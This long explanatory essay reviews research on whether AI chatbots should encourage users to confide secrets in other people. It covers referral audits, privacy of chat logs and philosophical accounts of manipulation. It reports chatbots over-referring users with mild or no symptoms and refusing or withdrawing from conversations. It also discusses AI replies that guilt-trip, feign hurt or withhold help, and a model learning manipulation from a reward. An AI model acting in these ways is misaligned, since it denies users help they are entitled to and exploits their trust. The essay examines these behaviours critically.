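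The measurements of persistence look reliable. One language model decided during each conversation whether a reply contained a referral, a second model checked afterwards, and the two agreed on 98.6% of replies. The findings about what else the chatbots wrote are less certain, because the researchers compared the second model's judgements with only one person's, on 100 replies. All the conversations were in English.

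### Milder distress and fictional characters

Most people who confide in a chatbot are not suicidal. Benson and colleagues tested milder disclosures, using 840 short statements based on two standard depression and anxiety questionnaires. The statements covered 42 symptoms, each at four levels of severity, with five wordings per level. The lowest level was no symptom, so for insomnia the levels ran from sleeping well to lying awake for a long time in the middle of the night.

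The researchers gave the statements to eight language models and counted how often each one recommended a mental health professional, another healthcare professional or a helpline. All eight recommended help far more often for a mild symptom than for none. They recommended it more often still as symptoms became more severe, but for some models this further increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Models also sometimes recommended help for statements that described no symptom, and all eight did so when told "My energy levels have not changed much."

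The models seem to have responded more to whether a symptom was present than to how severe it was. Someone who has slept badly for a few nights may not need advice to see a professional, and giving it anyway could teach people to ignore such advice when they do need it.

When a statement implied suicidal thoughts, all the models nearly always recommended some kind of help, which fits what Nepal and colleagues found in first replies. GPT-5-Mini always gave a helpline and rarely suggested a mental health professional, while three other models suggested professionals more often than helplines.

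A recommendation can also be easy to miss, because someone in distress may well stop reading before reaching it. The average reply was 358 words long, and when models gave a helpline, it came on average about two thirds of the way through. Google's Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 885 words before the first helpline.

The largest change came when the researchers told the models to play a character, using descriptions of popular Character.AI characters that each had more than 100 million chats. Most models then recommended help less than half as often, and referrals fell for every model even when the symptoms were severe. This could matter a great deal for people who confide in a companion character, since they may be serious while the model treats their words as part of a story. But a model that interrupted every sad scene with a helpline would be useless for fiction, and the statements in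 the test gave the models little way to tell whether a user was serious or playing a part.

Telling a model "Don't try to help me" before the disclosure also reduced referrals for nearly all of the models. An earlier message in which the user described coping reasonably well with life significantly reduced them for six of the eight. Making fewer referrals after such a message may be sensible if the person really is coping, but someone who always begins by insisting that they are fine could get less help.

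Six of the eight models were small ones that anyone can download, and the other two were cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, tested in March 2026. The leading chatbots may respond better to severity or to role-play. The study also relied on a language model to identify referrals, although its judgements agreed closely with a trained person's on 336 replies.

Benson and colleagues didn't count suggestions to talk to friends or family as referrals. Nepal and colleagues did, but their main results combine them with referrals to doctors and crisis lines. So neither audit shows how often chatbots encourage people to confide in someone they already know. Both audits also cover only mental health, and a person who has told only a chatbot about an affair or a gambling debt may have no mental health symptoms.

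## Should an AI that hears a secret encourage the user to tell someone?

An AI should usually encourage the user to tell someone, provided the user has someone safe to tell. The case for encouragement is strongest when a life is in danger and weakest when the user simply wants privacy. There is no case for it if the person most likely to hear the secret would hit the user or throw them out.

The argument for encouragement has four premises:

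1. The user would be better off if some person knew the secret.
2. That person could give the user something the AI can't.
3. The user would not tell anyone without a prompt.
4. A prompt would do more good than harm.

If all four claims are true of a user, an AI system should encourage that user to tell someone. But each claim is false of some users, so the argument doesn't justify encouraging every user to do so.

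### Is the user better off if someone knows?

That depends heavily on who finds out. Confiding went with better coping in Slepian's research, but hostile reactions went with worse symptoms in Ullman's.

How reliable the listener has to be depends on how much the user needs help. As a rough calculation, suppose a kind reaction would help the user by one unit and a hostile one would hurt by four. Telling is then worth the risk only if the chance of a kind reaction is above 80%. If the user is in danger, so that a kind reaction would help by eight units, the chance only has to be above one in three. Nobody can measure these units, but the calculation shows why it could make sense to tell an uncle about a suicide plan but not about an affair.

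Users may misjudge how someone will react to their secret, and an AI can fairly point out that listeners are often kinder than people fear. But a user who is considering telling their father, for example, has usually known him for years, and the AI knows only what the user has typed about him.

The premise also leaves out everyone except the user. A wife whose husband has secretly borrowed against their house would be better off knowing, whether or not telling her would make him feel better.

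### What can a person give that an AI can't?

A person can visit, drive someone to hospital, look after the children, or notice a month later that a friend has stopped eating. The premise is plainly true for secrets that call for this kind of help.

Whether an AI should encourage the user to tell someone is less clear when the secret only calls for a listener. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health experts, six of them clinicians and most of the others advocates, and concluded from the interviews that human connection is essential in a crisis. One expert, who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, argued that human connection is more worthwhile than turning to ChatGPT because it is harder. Difficulty alone is a poor reason, since many hard things are not worth doing. A better reason is that a friend who hears the worst and still wants to have lunch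 on Sunday has chosen to stay, and software can't make that choice.

People who work in mental health might be expected to value human care, but 79% of the 53 people who described their own crises in the same study were satisfied with their conversation with the AI. About 44% had used it to vent. Someone who only wanted to say something aloud may already have got what they wanted. In trials lasting several weeks, however, people who talked to a chatbot did not end up less lonely than a comparison group.

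### Would the user have told someone anyway?

Some people turn to others after talking to an AI. Of Ajmani's respondents, 20% sought professional care afterwards and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 22% tried a coping exercise the AI had suggested. One respondent called the AI a "life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to call their regular therapist in the morning.

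These figures show that confiding in an AI doesn't always stop people from telling a person. They can't show that the AI caused anyone to tell someone, because the study had no comparison group. Someone with a regular therapist might well have called them anyway. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, whose readers are presumably more willing than most to look for help.

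None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even those whose AI had kept recommending one. One grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep. The premise that users won't contact a helpline unprompted held for these people, but it doesn't justify a prompt unless the prompt can change what they do.

Encouraging a user to tell someone does little harm if they were about to do so anyway. The AI can also ask whether anyone else knows, to find out if the encouragement is needed.

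### Can a prompt do harm?

The best evidence of harm comes from people who felt pushed away by a chatbot. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals, in which a model declines to engage with what the user has said or changes the subject, often while recommending professional help. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them.

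One user felt he was losing a friend when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject. Another mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the AI advised him to speak to a doctor. He found such advice infantilising because he already knew he could call one. A professional who reviewed examples thought that a user who received only a crisis number might feel "the AI is hanging up on them".

Others could not use the help the AI recommended. One woman with a disability no longer trusted the American crisis line 988 because it had checked her location, and she worried that a call could bring the police. Suggestions to walk outside also upset her because they ignored her disability. Tang and colleagues point out that people often turned to AI because they distrusted professional care or couldn't get it.

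But people can resent a prompt and later be glad of it. The user who felt he was losing a friend came to think that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened sooner, though he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), participants in the survey rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.49 on average and the long-term effects at 4.07, about neutral. The examples they rated came largely from online complaints, so these averages may be too low.

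Much of the harm in these accounts came from the AI withdrawing, and an AI can encourage the user to tell someone without withdrawing. It can ask whether the user's sister knows, for example, and then keep talking. The study is therefore strong evidence against ending a conversation with a referral, but weaker evidence against suggesting that the user also confide in someone.

### A bridge or a listener

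Ajmani and colleagues want AI to be a bridge to other people. They base this on the "stages of change" model from health psychology, in which people move from contemplation, where they know they have a problem but aren't ready to act on it, through preparation, where they become more ready, to action. Someone who tells a chatbot about a crisis is at least contemplating getting help, but may be far from ready to call a stranger.

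The researchers recommend "bridge conversations", in which the AI helps the user think of one person to contact, work out what to say and practise saying it. Giving only a helpline number leaves out this preparation. One of the experts suggested asking whether the user had a place or person to go to the next day for support. The AI would also try to reduce the immediate danger, since a person can be contemplating both suicide and getting help.

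The proposal fits what frustrated users describe better than repeating a phone number does. But Ajmani's team based it on written accounts and interviews and did not test it. They acknowledge that it may not suit someone who needs help immediately. They also worry that some users could confide in an AI and never go on to a person, so they want systems to detect when a user keeps disclosing crises while avoiding people.

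Shi and colleagues found that a month of personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI, and they want AI systems to periodically prompt users to share their concerns with other people. Such prompts could counter a gradual drift that no single conversation would reveal. But some would come at a bad moment, such as just after a user has explained that her family stopped speaking to her.

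Others would rather the AI just listened. The disabled woman in Tang's study proposed a "listening mode" for subjects on which the AI can't give reliable advice. The AI would respond differently but let users keep talking. She said that chatbots saved her energy for the people she was able to see, so they already seem to support her contact with people. She also said that losing ChatGPT would leave her "more alone and more sad" and wouldn't give her a fuller social life.

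This view has a long history in psychotherapy. Carl Rogers, the American psychologist whose style ELIZA's DOCTOR script imitated, held that people can usually find their own way forward if a listener understands and accepts them. A listener who keeps suggesting other people to talk to may seem unwilling to listen.

Respect for users' autonomy also favours listening, because adults are entitled to decide who knows about their lives. But this is a much stronger objection to pressuring users to tell someone than to suggesting it. A good friend who hears a secret may well ask, "Have you told anyone else?", and nobody would think the question disrespectful. Asking again at every meeting after a clear no would be disrespectful, unless something serious had changed.

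### Five secrets

People have a reason to wait before telling a secret whenever waiting is safe, because they can still tell it later but can't take it back once they have told it.

For someone who intends to kill themselves tonight, waiting is not safe. An AI should encourage them straight away to contact an emergency service or a person who can be with them, even a neighbour they would find it awkward to tell. If they refuse, the AI should suggest it again, because preventing a death matters far more than avoiding an awkward conversation.

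An AI has more time when a user sometimes wishes they were dead but has no plan. One clinician in Tang's study made a similar distinction, describing more concern as a person reports a plan, the means to carry it out and a past attempt. The AI can use that time to find out why the user has told nobody. For the carer in Varadarajan's survey who feared a hospital admission, working out who could look after the husband might have helped more than another phone number. There is little evidence on people in the greatest danger, since only four of Ajmani's 53 respondents described active suicidal thoughts as the reason they turned to AI.

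Abuse is different because the person a user would normally confide in may be the abuser. One of Ajmani's respondents was having problems with their boyfriend, who was their only support. The account doesn't mention violence, but it shows how advice to talk to a loved one can send someone back to the person they are having trouble with.

Suppose a woman tells an AI that her husband hits her. The AI has good reason to encourage her to contact a domestic abuse service, because the service could help her find somewhere to go and the AI can't. But if she tells his mother or a mutual friend, he may find out, and violence can get worse when a victim tries to leave. Before suggesting anyone, the AI should ask who is safe to tell and whether her husband can read her messages.

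If the victim is a child, the AI should encourage them more firmly to tell someone, because a child can't move out or easily judge the danger. That could be a teacher, a doctor or a children's helpline. A teacher may have a legal duty to report what the child says, and the AI should say so if the child asks what will happen.

For a gay teenager in a hostile home, the danger comes mainly from telling. A 15-year-old whose parents have said they would disown a gay child could lose his home by coming out, and he can't undo the disclosure if it goes badly. Youth is usually a reason to involve a parent, but this boy has reason not to tell his parents yet because he depends on them. An adult in Ajmani's study was in a similar position and turned to AI because they were not out and lived in a homophobic area among judgmental people.

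If a 15-year-old boy tells an AI that he is gay and hasn't told his parents, the AI could mention that some friends, teachers and youth groups would be supportive, and leave the choice to him. If he were 25 and had his own flat, he would risk less by telling his parents, though it would still be his decision. If he became suicidal at 15, he would need an adult's help quickly, but he could tell the adult that he was in danger without saying that he was gay. People can often get help by telling only part of a secret, and an AI can help them work out which part.

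A concealed debt gets worse with time, though rarely within a day. If a man owes £20,000 at 25% interest and pays nothing, he will owe about £5,000 more after a year. His wife may be planning to spend money they no longer have. The AI can reasonably tell him that she has a stake in this and that waiting will cost them both. He could see a debt adviser first, so he has a plan to show her. The AI would have much less reason to press him if he owed £800 and expected to pay it off by March. It would have good reason not to press him if his wife were violent.

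An AI has the least reason to encourage a user to tell someone when the secret is grief. A man whose brother died in the spring may talk to an AI about him every Sunday because he doesn't want his colleagues' sympathy. He is in no danger, and he can tell them next year if he changes his mind. The AI should listen, and might ask once whether he has anyone to remember his brother with. If he had stopped eating or going to work, or if he were 13, the AI should encourage him to tell someone how badly he was coping.

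### When the system tells someone itself

When an AI encourages a user to tell someone, the user still decides whether to do it, which is not the case when a company contacts a relative or the police itself. A mistaken suggestion is usually just irritating, but a mistaken call to the police could send officers to the home of someone who was writing a short story. A company therefore needs much stronger evidence of danger to contact someone than an AI needs to suggest that the user do so. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is a middle course, since the user chooses the person and agrees to the contact in advance.

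Therapists work under rules that allow both. One clinician whom Tang and colleagues interviewed tells every patient that she is a mandated reporter, meaning the law requires her to report certain dangers, and that she has to act if she fears a patient will kill themselves. Therapists may also have duties to other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

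Breaking a confidence can damage trust even when it is justified. Another clinician described clients who got upset when she intervened because of their suicidal intent, and who decided to tell her nothing more. She hoped to repair the relationship afterwards, but doubted that an AI could.

A confidant who never reveals a secret can still encourage the person who shared it to tell someone else. A Catholic priest, for example, may not reveal what he hears in confession, even to save a life, but he can urge the person to go to the police. Many American states require clergy to report child abuse, though most make an exception for confession.

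Helplines differ on whether to intervene without a caller's consent. American crisis lines may trace a caller and send the police without consent if they judge the risk to be imminent. Trans Lifeline, a support line run by transgender people, does not call emergency services unless the caller consents. Callers who fear the police might confide more in a line that requires consent, but such a line would be unable to rescue some callers who are about to die.

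AI companies have no settled duty of this kind. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) describes how an 18-year-old killed five students and an education assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker for violent content about eight months earlier, but a second account remained active. Victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence.

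In a separate case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A therapist can ask each of a few dozen patients what they meant, while a company with hundreds of millions of users mostly has text, much of it fiction, jokes or anger. That is a good reason to give the company a narrower duty than a therapist's, but a weak reason to give it none once its own staff have judged an account dangerous enough to ban.

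Both lawsuits concern danger to other people, and the victims never had a say. When only the user is at risk, there is more reason to let the user decide, unless death is close or the user is a child.

### What the company owes as holder of the secret

When a user confides in an AI, the company that runs it usually keeps an exact written copy, which courts can demand. A friend, by contrast, might forget the details or refuse to repeat them.

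In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who was charged with securities fraud, to hand over notes for his legal defence that he had drafted with Claude (Arshad, *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*, 2026). The Washington Post found about a dozen legal proceedings over two years in which chatbot logs appeared in public court records. In many of them, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026), investigators got the logs from the user's own device, not from the AI company, so better privacy at the company would not have protected those users. A dozen cases is very few compared with the number of people who use chatbots, although the count covers only logs that became public.

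The law protects some conversations between people in ways it generally doesn't protect conversations with chatbots. Courts usually can't make a lawyer repeat what a client said in confidence, and many places protect what people tell therapists and clergy in a similar way. If a user starts to confess to a crime, an AI may help most by encouraging them to stop typing and call a lawyer.

Other people can sometimes read chats without a court order. Tech Times UK reports that administrators of workplace AI accounts may be able to read employees' conversations, so if someone tells an AI about a violent boss, the boss's company might see it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. In another privacy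 suit, OpenAI argues that the plaintiff accepted terms that expressly warn of disclosure to third parties, according to a filing quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

That defence may succeed in court, but it is a poor account of what the company owes. Most people in DuckDuckGo's survey didn't realise that the police can subpoena AI chats, so a warning in the terms of use evidently doesn't reach many of its intended readers.

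A company can also go bankrupt and sell its users' secrets. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The chats were linked to internet addresses and, for users the company had flagged, to risk scores.

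The attorneys general argued that the buyer would not have to delete a user's chats on request and could use them without limits. They also said Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

On 2 December, Character.AI named a company called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for its platform, at more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says chats will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts and characters, but accounts belonging to users under 18 will not be transferred. The sale still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

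Leaving out minors' accounts addresses the most serious objection, at least for minors who gave their real age. Many adults will also be glad to keep their chats. But someone who told a character about an assault in 2024 chose to trust one company, and now has to trust another. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the original agreement, promises about users' privacy would end when the deal closed. It would be fairer to ask each adult before moving their chats, and to delete the chats of those who said no or never replied.

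Helping a user tell someone a secret can leave a fuller record of it. A man who spends three evenings practising with an AI how to tell his wife about a debt leaves a detailed account of it, which her lawyer might ask for if they divorce. Ajmani and colleagues recognise that bridge conversations may require collecting more information, and keeping it longer, than a quick referral does. They want companies to collect as little as possible, never train models on conversations about a crisis, and let users decide what to delete. They also note that suicide-related acts are illegal in some countries, and that in the United States leaked crisis data could affect someone's job or benefits.

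### Should users know this before they confide?

In Tang and colleagues' interviews, users and professionals wanted AI systems to explain their limits before people confide in them. Clinicians compared this to informed consent, in which a patient learns what to expect before agreeing to treatment. They thought generic disclaimers were not enough. One suggested something like a medicine label, listing signs that the AI had stopped helping and started doing harm.

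The argument for warning people is that they can't sensibly choose a confidant without knowing who else might hear. Someone who picks a chatbot over a therapist because they fear a hospital admission is assuming the company won't alert anyone. If the company might contact the police, the user has a right to know that before describing a suicide plan.

The argument against warning users that staff may review their conversations is that it could silence people who have nobody else to tell. One participant in Pineda's robot experiment kept quiet for fear that their words would be repeated. A suicidal user who reads the warning might close the app and tell no one. No study has measured how many people a warning would deter, or how many would tell a person instead.

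Hiding the rules is still a bad way to get people to talk. It works only until users find out, perhaps from a news report about someone else's chats, and they might then stop trusting any AI with anything serious. Therapists have long warned clients about such rules, and people still confide in them.

The app should explain in a few plain sentences who can read the chats, when the company would contact someone, and how to delete a conversation. If users see this when they first open the app, or when they first raise something personal, they can decide calmly what to share. The same words straight after a confession would sound like a police caution. A company that keeps and shares less data can give a truthful warning that frightens fewer people away.

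## How can an AI encourage this without manipulating the user?

An AI can encourage someone to confide in a person without manipulating them if it is open about what it is doing, gives true reasons for and against, and lets the user refuse without losing anything. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so a reply can count as manipulative under one definition but not another.

### Nudges

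The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the word "nudge" for a change in how a choice is presented that makes people more likely to pick one option, without forbidding the others or making them more expensive. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level is nudging customers to eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. A chatbot could nudge a user to contact their sister by ending the conversation with a message to her that is ready to send.

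Defenders of nudges point out that some influence is unavoidable, because the surgeon has to give one of the figures first. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, but deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, almost anything a chatbot writes to someone with a secret may affect whether they reveal it, but that doesn't excuse choosing the words only for their effect.

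Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), object that nudges that exploit flaws in people's thinking reduce people's control over their own choices, even though every option remains open. Luc Bovens, in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), adds that such nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them, and that people who are constantly nudged may never learn to choose well for themselves.

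Both objections are stronger when an AI nudges someone to reveal a secret than when a nudge leads him to choose a salad, which he only has to eat. If the AI nudges him into texting his sister at midnight that he has something to tell her, he still has to talk to her in the morning, and he may not be ready.

### What counts as manipulation?

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason, as hypnosis does in films. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is too narrow if taken literally, because people can still think while someone nags them or makes them feel guilty. It is too broad if it covers every appeal to feeling, because it would then include asking someone to imagine how they would feel in another person's place.

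A second account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. On this view, a guilt trip is manipulative because it makes someone feel guiltier than they should.

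*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. This covers an app that learns when a gambler is weakest and sends an offer then, but it doesn't easily cover nagging, which users usually notice.

Some philosophers count pressure that falls short of force as a form of manipulation, alongside trickery. In one of their examples, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to avoid upsetting him. Noggle has since tried to unite the two by arguing that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement.

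These accounts can differ on a single sentence. Suppose a man is hiding a £20,000 debt from his wife, and an AI tells him, "You said you never forgave your father for hiding his debts."

The sentence doesn't bypass his reason, since he can consider whether he is behaving like his father. It would be trickery if the comparison were unfair. His memory of being lied to is relevant to a debt that could lose his family their home, but the same reminder over an £800 overdraft might make him feel far too guilty.

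Susser and colleagues would care why the AI brought up the man's father. The AI is covertly exploiting a weakness if it did so because he ignores arguments about interest rates but gives way whenever he thinks about his father, and doesn't realise this. That holds even if the comparison is fair. The AI could avoid this by telling him that it is bringing up his father because he made the comparison last week, and asking whether the comparison is unfair.

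### Why an AI confidant needs extra care

Advertisers usually have to guess people's weak points. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites journalists' finding that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". Someone who confides in a chatbot may tell it directly that they feel worthless, and who first made them feel that way.

The conversation is also private, so nobody is there to interrupt the chatbot, and the user may have no one to ask whether its advice sounds right. If a man's brother pressed him at dinner to confess something to his wife, somebody else at the table might tell the brother to leave it alone.

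Users may also overlook the interests of the company behind a chatbot. The company may want them to stay longer, or it may want a record showing that it told them to get help. People are wary of advice from a car salesman, or from a relative who stands to inherit, but a chatbot has no obvious stake in whether they talk to their sister. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites research in which people trusted humanlike machines more and complied with them more.

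A model could learn to manipulate users without anyone at the company intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests many versions of an app and keeps whichever produces more of some behaviour. Similarly, if a company rewarded a model whenever users reported telling someone their secret, the model might learn to make users feel guilty for keeping it. Philosophers disagree about whether a system without intentions can manipulate, but one proposal is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent it.

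### Eight replies, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks eight replies an AI could give after hearing a secret, by how hard they push the user to tell someone. It also shows whether each reply counts as manipulative under each account.

| Reply | Bypasses reason? | Trickery? | Hidden exploitation? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing about telling anyone | No | No | No | No |
| Ask whether anyone else knows | No | No | No | No |
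| Ask what makes telling hard | No | No | Only if the AI secretly uses the answer as a lever | No |
| Offer to rehearse | No | No | No | No |
| Give reasons to tell | No | If they are false or one-sided | If the AI secretly picks them to hit a weak spot | No |
| Repeat the advice | No | No | No | Yes, if it wears the user down |
| Feign hurt | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold help until the user tells | No | No | No | Yes |

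Saying nothing is not always the most ethical choice. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and the opposite vice includes failing to give helpful advice or letting a drunk guest drive home. Silence can also be manipulative, for example if an app avoids mentioning other people because lonely users stay longer.

Asking the user what makes it hard to tell someone is probably the most useful of the mild replies, and current chatbots rarely do it when they urge a suicidal user to seek help. But the answer gives the AI power over the user. If a woman says she is afraid her mother will cry, the AI can help her prepare for that, or it can use the fear to pressure her by saying her mother would cry much harder if she heard it from someone else.

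Offering to rehearse the conversation puts a little more pressure on the user, because someone who has practised the first sentence is closer to saying it. The AI can balance this by also offering to practise how to decline to answer if someone asks.

Repeating the advice is a borderline case of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists continual nagging among the tactics people reasonably call manipulation. It also suggests that someone who keeps offering unwelcome but rational arguments is going too far without manipulating anyone.

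The last reply shows why no one should rely on a single account of manipulation. An AI that says "I'll help you with your budget once you've told your wife" hides nothing and tells no lies, and the man can think about the offer as long as he likes. Only the pressure account counts this as manipulation. A company that checked only for hidden influence might stop its AI from mentioning the man's father but still let it withhold help with his budget until he told his wife.

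Most philosophers think the wrongness of manipulation can be outweighed, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. That would excuse an AI for pressuring someone with repeated advice when they are about to kill themselves. Feigning hurt is much harder to defend, even then, because a suicidal person who already feels like a burden would have the AI's feelings to worry about too.

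### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a well-studied method that counsellors use to encourage people who are unsure about making a change. The counsellor first builds a working relationship, then agrees with the client on what to discuss, draws out the client's own reasons for change, and helps them plan it. The counsellor mostly asks open questions, acknowledges the client's strengths, and repeats back and summarises what the client has said.

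Most of the persuasion happens in the third step. Suppose a man says, "I should tell my sister, but she'll worry." The counsellor might answer, "Part of you wants her to know," and ask him to say more about that. The counsellor would respect his fear but not invite him to dwell on it.

Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, argue that motivational interviewing can be manipulative, because drawing out reasons on only one side may keep people from weighing good reasons on the other. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed the method, say there is no reason for it to work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. Black and Forsberg find this implausible, since reinforcing almost anything people say in favour of a change may influence them.

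Miller and Rollnick themselves say it would be unethical to use motivational interviewing to sell products or to get people to consent to research. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, they also deny that it is a way of tricking people into doing what the counsellor wants. But according to Withers (2009), in *Motivational Interviewing*, Miller had already discussed what was manipulative about the approach in 1994.

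When a counsellor should not steer a client's choice, a neutral alternative is decisional balance, which gives equal time to the reasons for and against. The UNC School of Medicine (2025) lists whether to donate a kidney to a relative and whether to have an abortion among such choices. Black and Forsberg think counsellors also have to decide whether to steer when a client hasn't told others about having HIV. They would allow steering if a sexual partner is at risk of infection.

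Giving both sides equal time can still influence the user, however. In experiments by Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), people who were undecided about a goal became less committed to it after considering both sides. An AI that lists the pros and cons of telling a sister may therefore make an undecided user less likely to tell her.

Motivational interviewing is also less powerful than this debate might suggest. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* cites a meta-analysis of 119 studies in which the method did slightly better than other interventions (*d* = 0.22). *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders* found almost no effect on patients' motivation to change (0.03), though few of the studies had comparable scores.

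Software can already conduct motivational interviews. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes MIBot, which uses a language model to help smokers who are unsure about quitting, and reports that an earlier, partly scripted version significantly changed smokers' readiness to quit. But almost everyone agrees that smokers would be better off if they quit, and there is no such agreement about telling a secret.

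### A booklet for deciding whether to tell an employer

CORAL, short for "Conceal or Reveal", is a decision aid that helps job seekers with a mental health condition choose whether to tell employers about it. Employers can't make adjustments for a condition they don't know about, but they may discriminate against people who tell them. The 12-page booklet covers the pros and cons of telling, the reader's needs and values, and when and whom to tell. In the last section, the reader records a decision.

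*Decision aid on disclosure of mental health status to an employer* (Henderson, Brohan and colleagues, 2013) tested a decision-aid booklet with 80 people in London who were using employment services and were undecided about disclosure. Half received the booklet as well as their usual support. The study measured decisional conflict, which is how uncertain and dissatisfied people feel about a choice, on a 100-point scale. After three months, the average score had fallen by 22.7 points in the group that received the booklet and by 11.2 points in the other group.

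The booklet did not clearly make people more or less likely to tell an employer. Of those who answered the question after three months, 6 of 25 in the booklet group and 9 of 23 in the other group had told an employer aloud while applying for a job, while 8 of 25 and 5 of 23 had done so in writing. People in the booklet group seem to have felt better about the choice, but they were no further along in making it than the other group, and some had trouble filling in the last section.

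One employment team found the booklet incompatible with its "pro-disclosure" philosophy. A company that wants its AI to favour human connection might raise the same objection. Henderson and colleagues, by contrast, warn against employment programmes that pressure people to disclose.

A larger Dutch trial combined a version of the booklet with stigma training for employment advisers. Janssens, Joosen and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of a Stigma Awareness Intervention on Reemployment*, followed 153 unemployed people. After six months, 51% of those in the programme had found paid work, compared with 26% of the others. After a year, 49% of those in the programme and 23% of the others had kept a job for at least three months.

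These are large differences, but the researchers randomised eight organisations, not individual people, so one or two unusually good job centres could have produced much of the result. The programme also didn't reduce decisional conflict, which is how the booklet was supposed to help, so the advisers' training may have mattered more.

Decision aids can also work online. *Adaptation and Implementation of an Employee Mental Health Disclosure Decision Aid Tool* (2023) reports that in an earlier randomised trial, a web-based aid called READY? helped employees decide whether to disclose a condition at work and improved their mental health. *Using nominal group technique to select an HIV status disclosure decision aid* describes an effort to choose a similar tool for people with HIV in Georgia.

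A chatbot could work through the same headings with someone who is hiding a debt or a miscarriage. But every reader of a booklet sees the same words, so anyone can check whether it is fair. A chatbot could spend ten minutes on the reasons to tell and one minute on the reasons not to, and the user might not notice.

### Honest, Open, Proud

In the Honest, Open, Proud programme, people who have experienced mental illness lead small groups of others who are deciding whether to tell anyone about theirs. Three two-hour lessons cover the pros and cons of telling, how much to tell and to whom, and how to tell one's story. In a fourth lesson three weeks later, participants discuss what happened when they told people or chose not to. The programme does not aim to make anyone disclose.

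In the largest trial so far, Rüsch, Schulz and colleagues randomly assigned 457 adults in Germany to the Honest, Open, Proud programme plus usual care or to usual care alone (*Real-World Effectiveness of the Peer-Led Honest, Open, Proud Programme for Self-Stigma*, 2026). After six weeks, participants in the programme had less self-stigma, the tendency to apply negative stereotypes to oneself. The effect was small (*d* = −0.24), the same size as Rüsch and Kösters had found by pooling five smaller trials (*Honest, Open, Proud to support disclosure decisions and to decrease stigma's impact*, 2021). The effect in the 2026 trial shrank to −0.16 after six months.

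Participants were also less ashamed and less depressed after six weeks, but their attitudes to telling family, friends or colleagues did not change significantly. Rüsch and colleagues infer that the programme helps people choose for themselves instead of making them favour disclosure. That seems plausible. The trial didn't study whom people told, but it does suggest that someone can feel less ashamed of a secret without being pushed to reveal it.

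It's less clear that a chatbot could achieve this with the same lessons. Anyone who joins one of these groups has already told several people that they have a mental illness and met others who have one too. The comparison group had no such meetings, so being with other members may have helped as much as the lessons.

### Apps that try to keep their users

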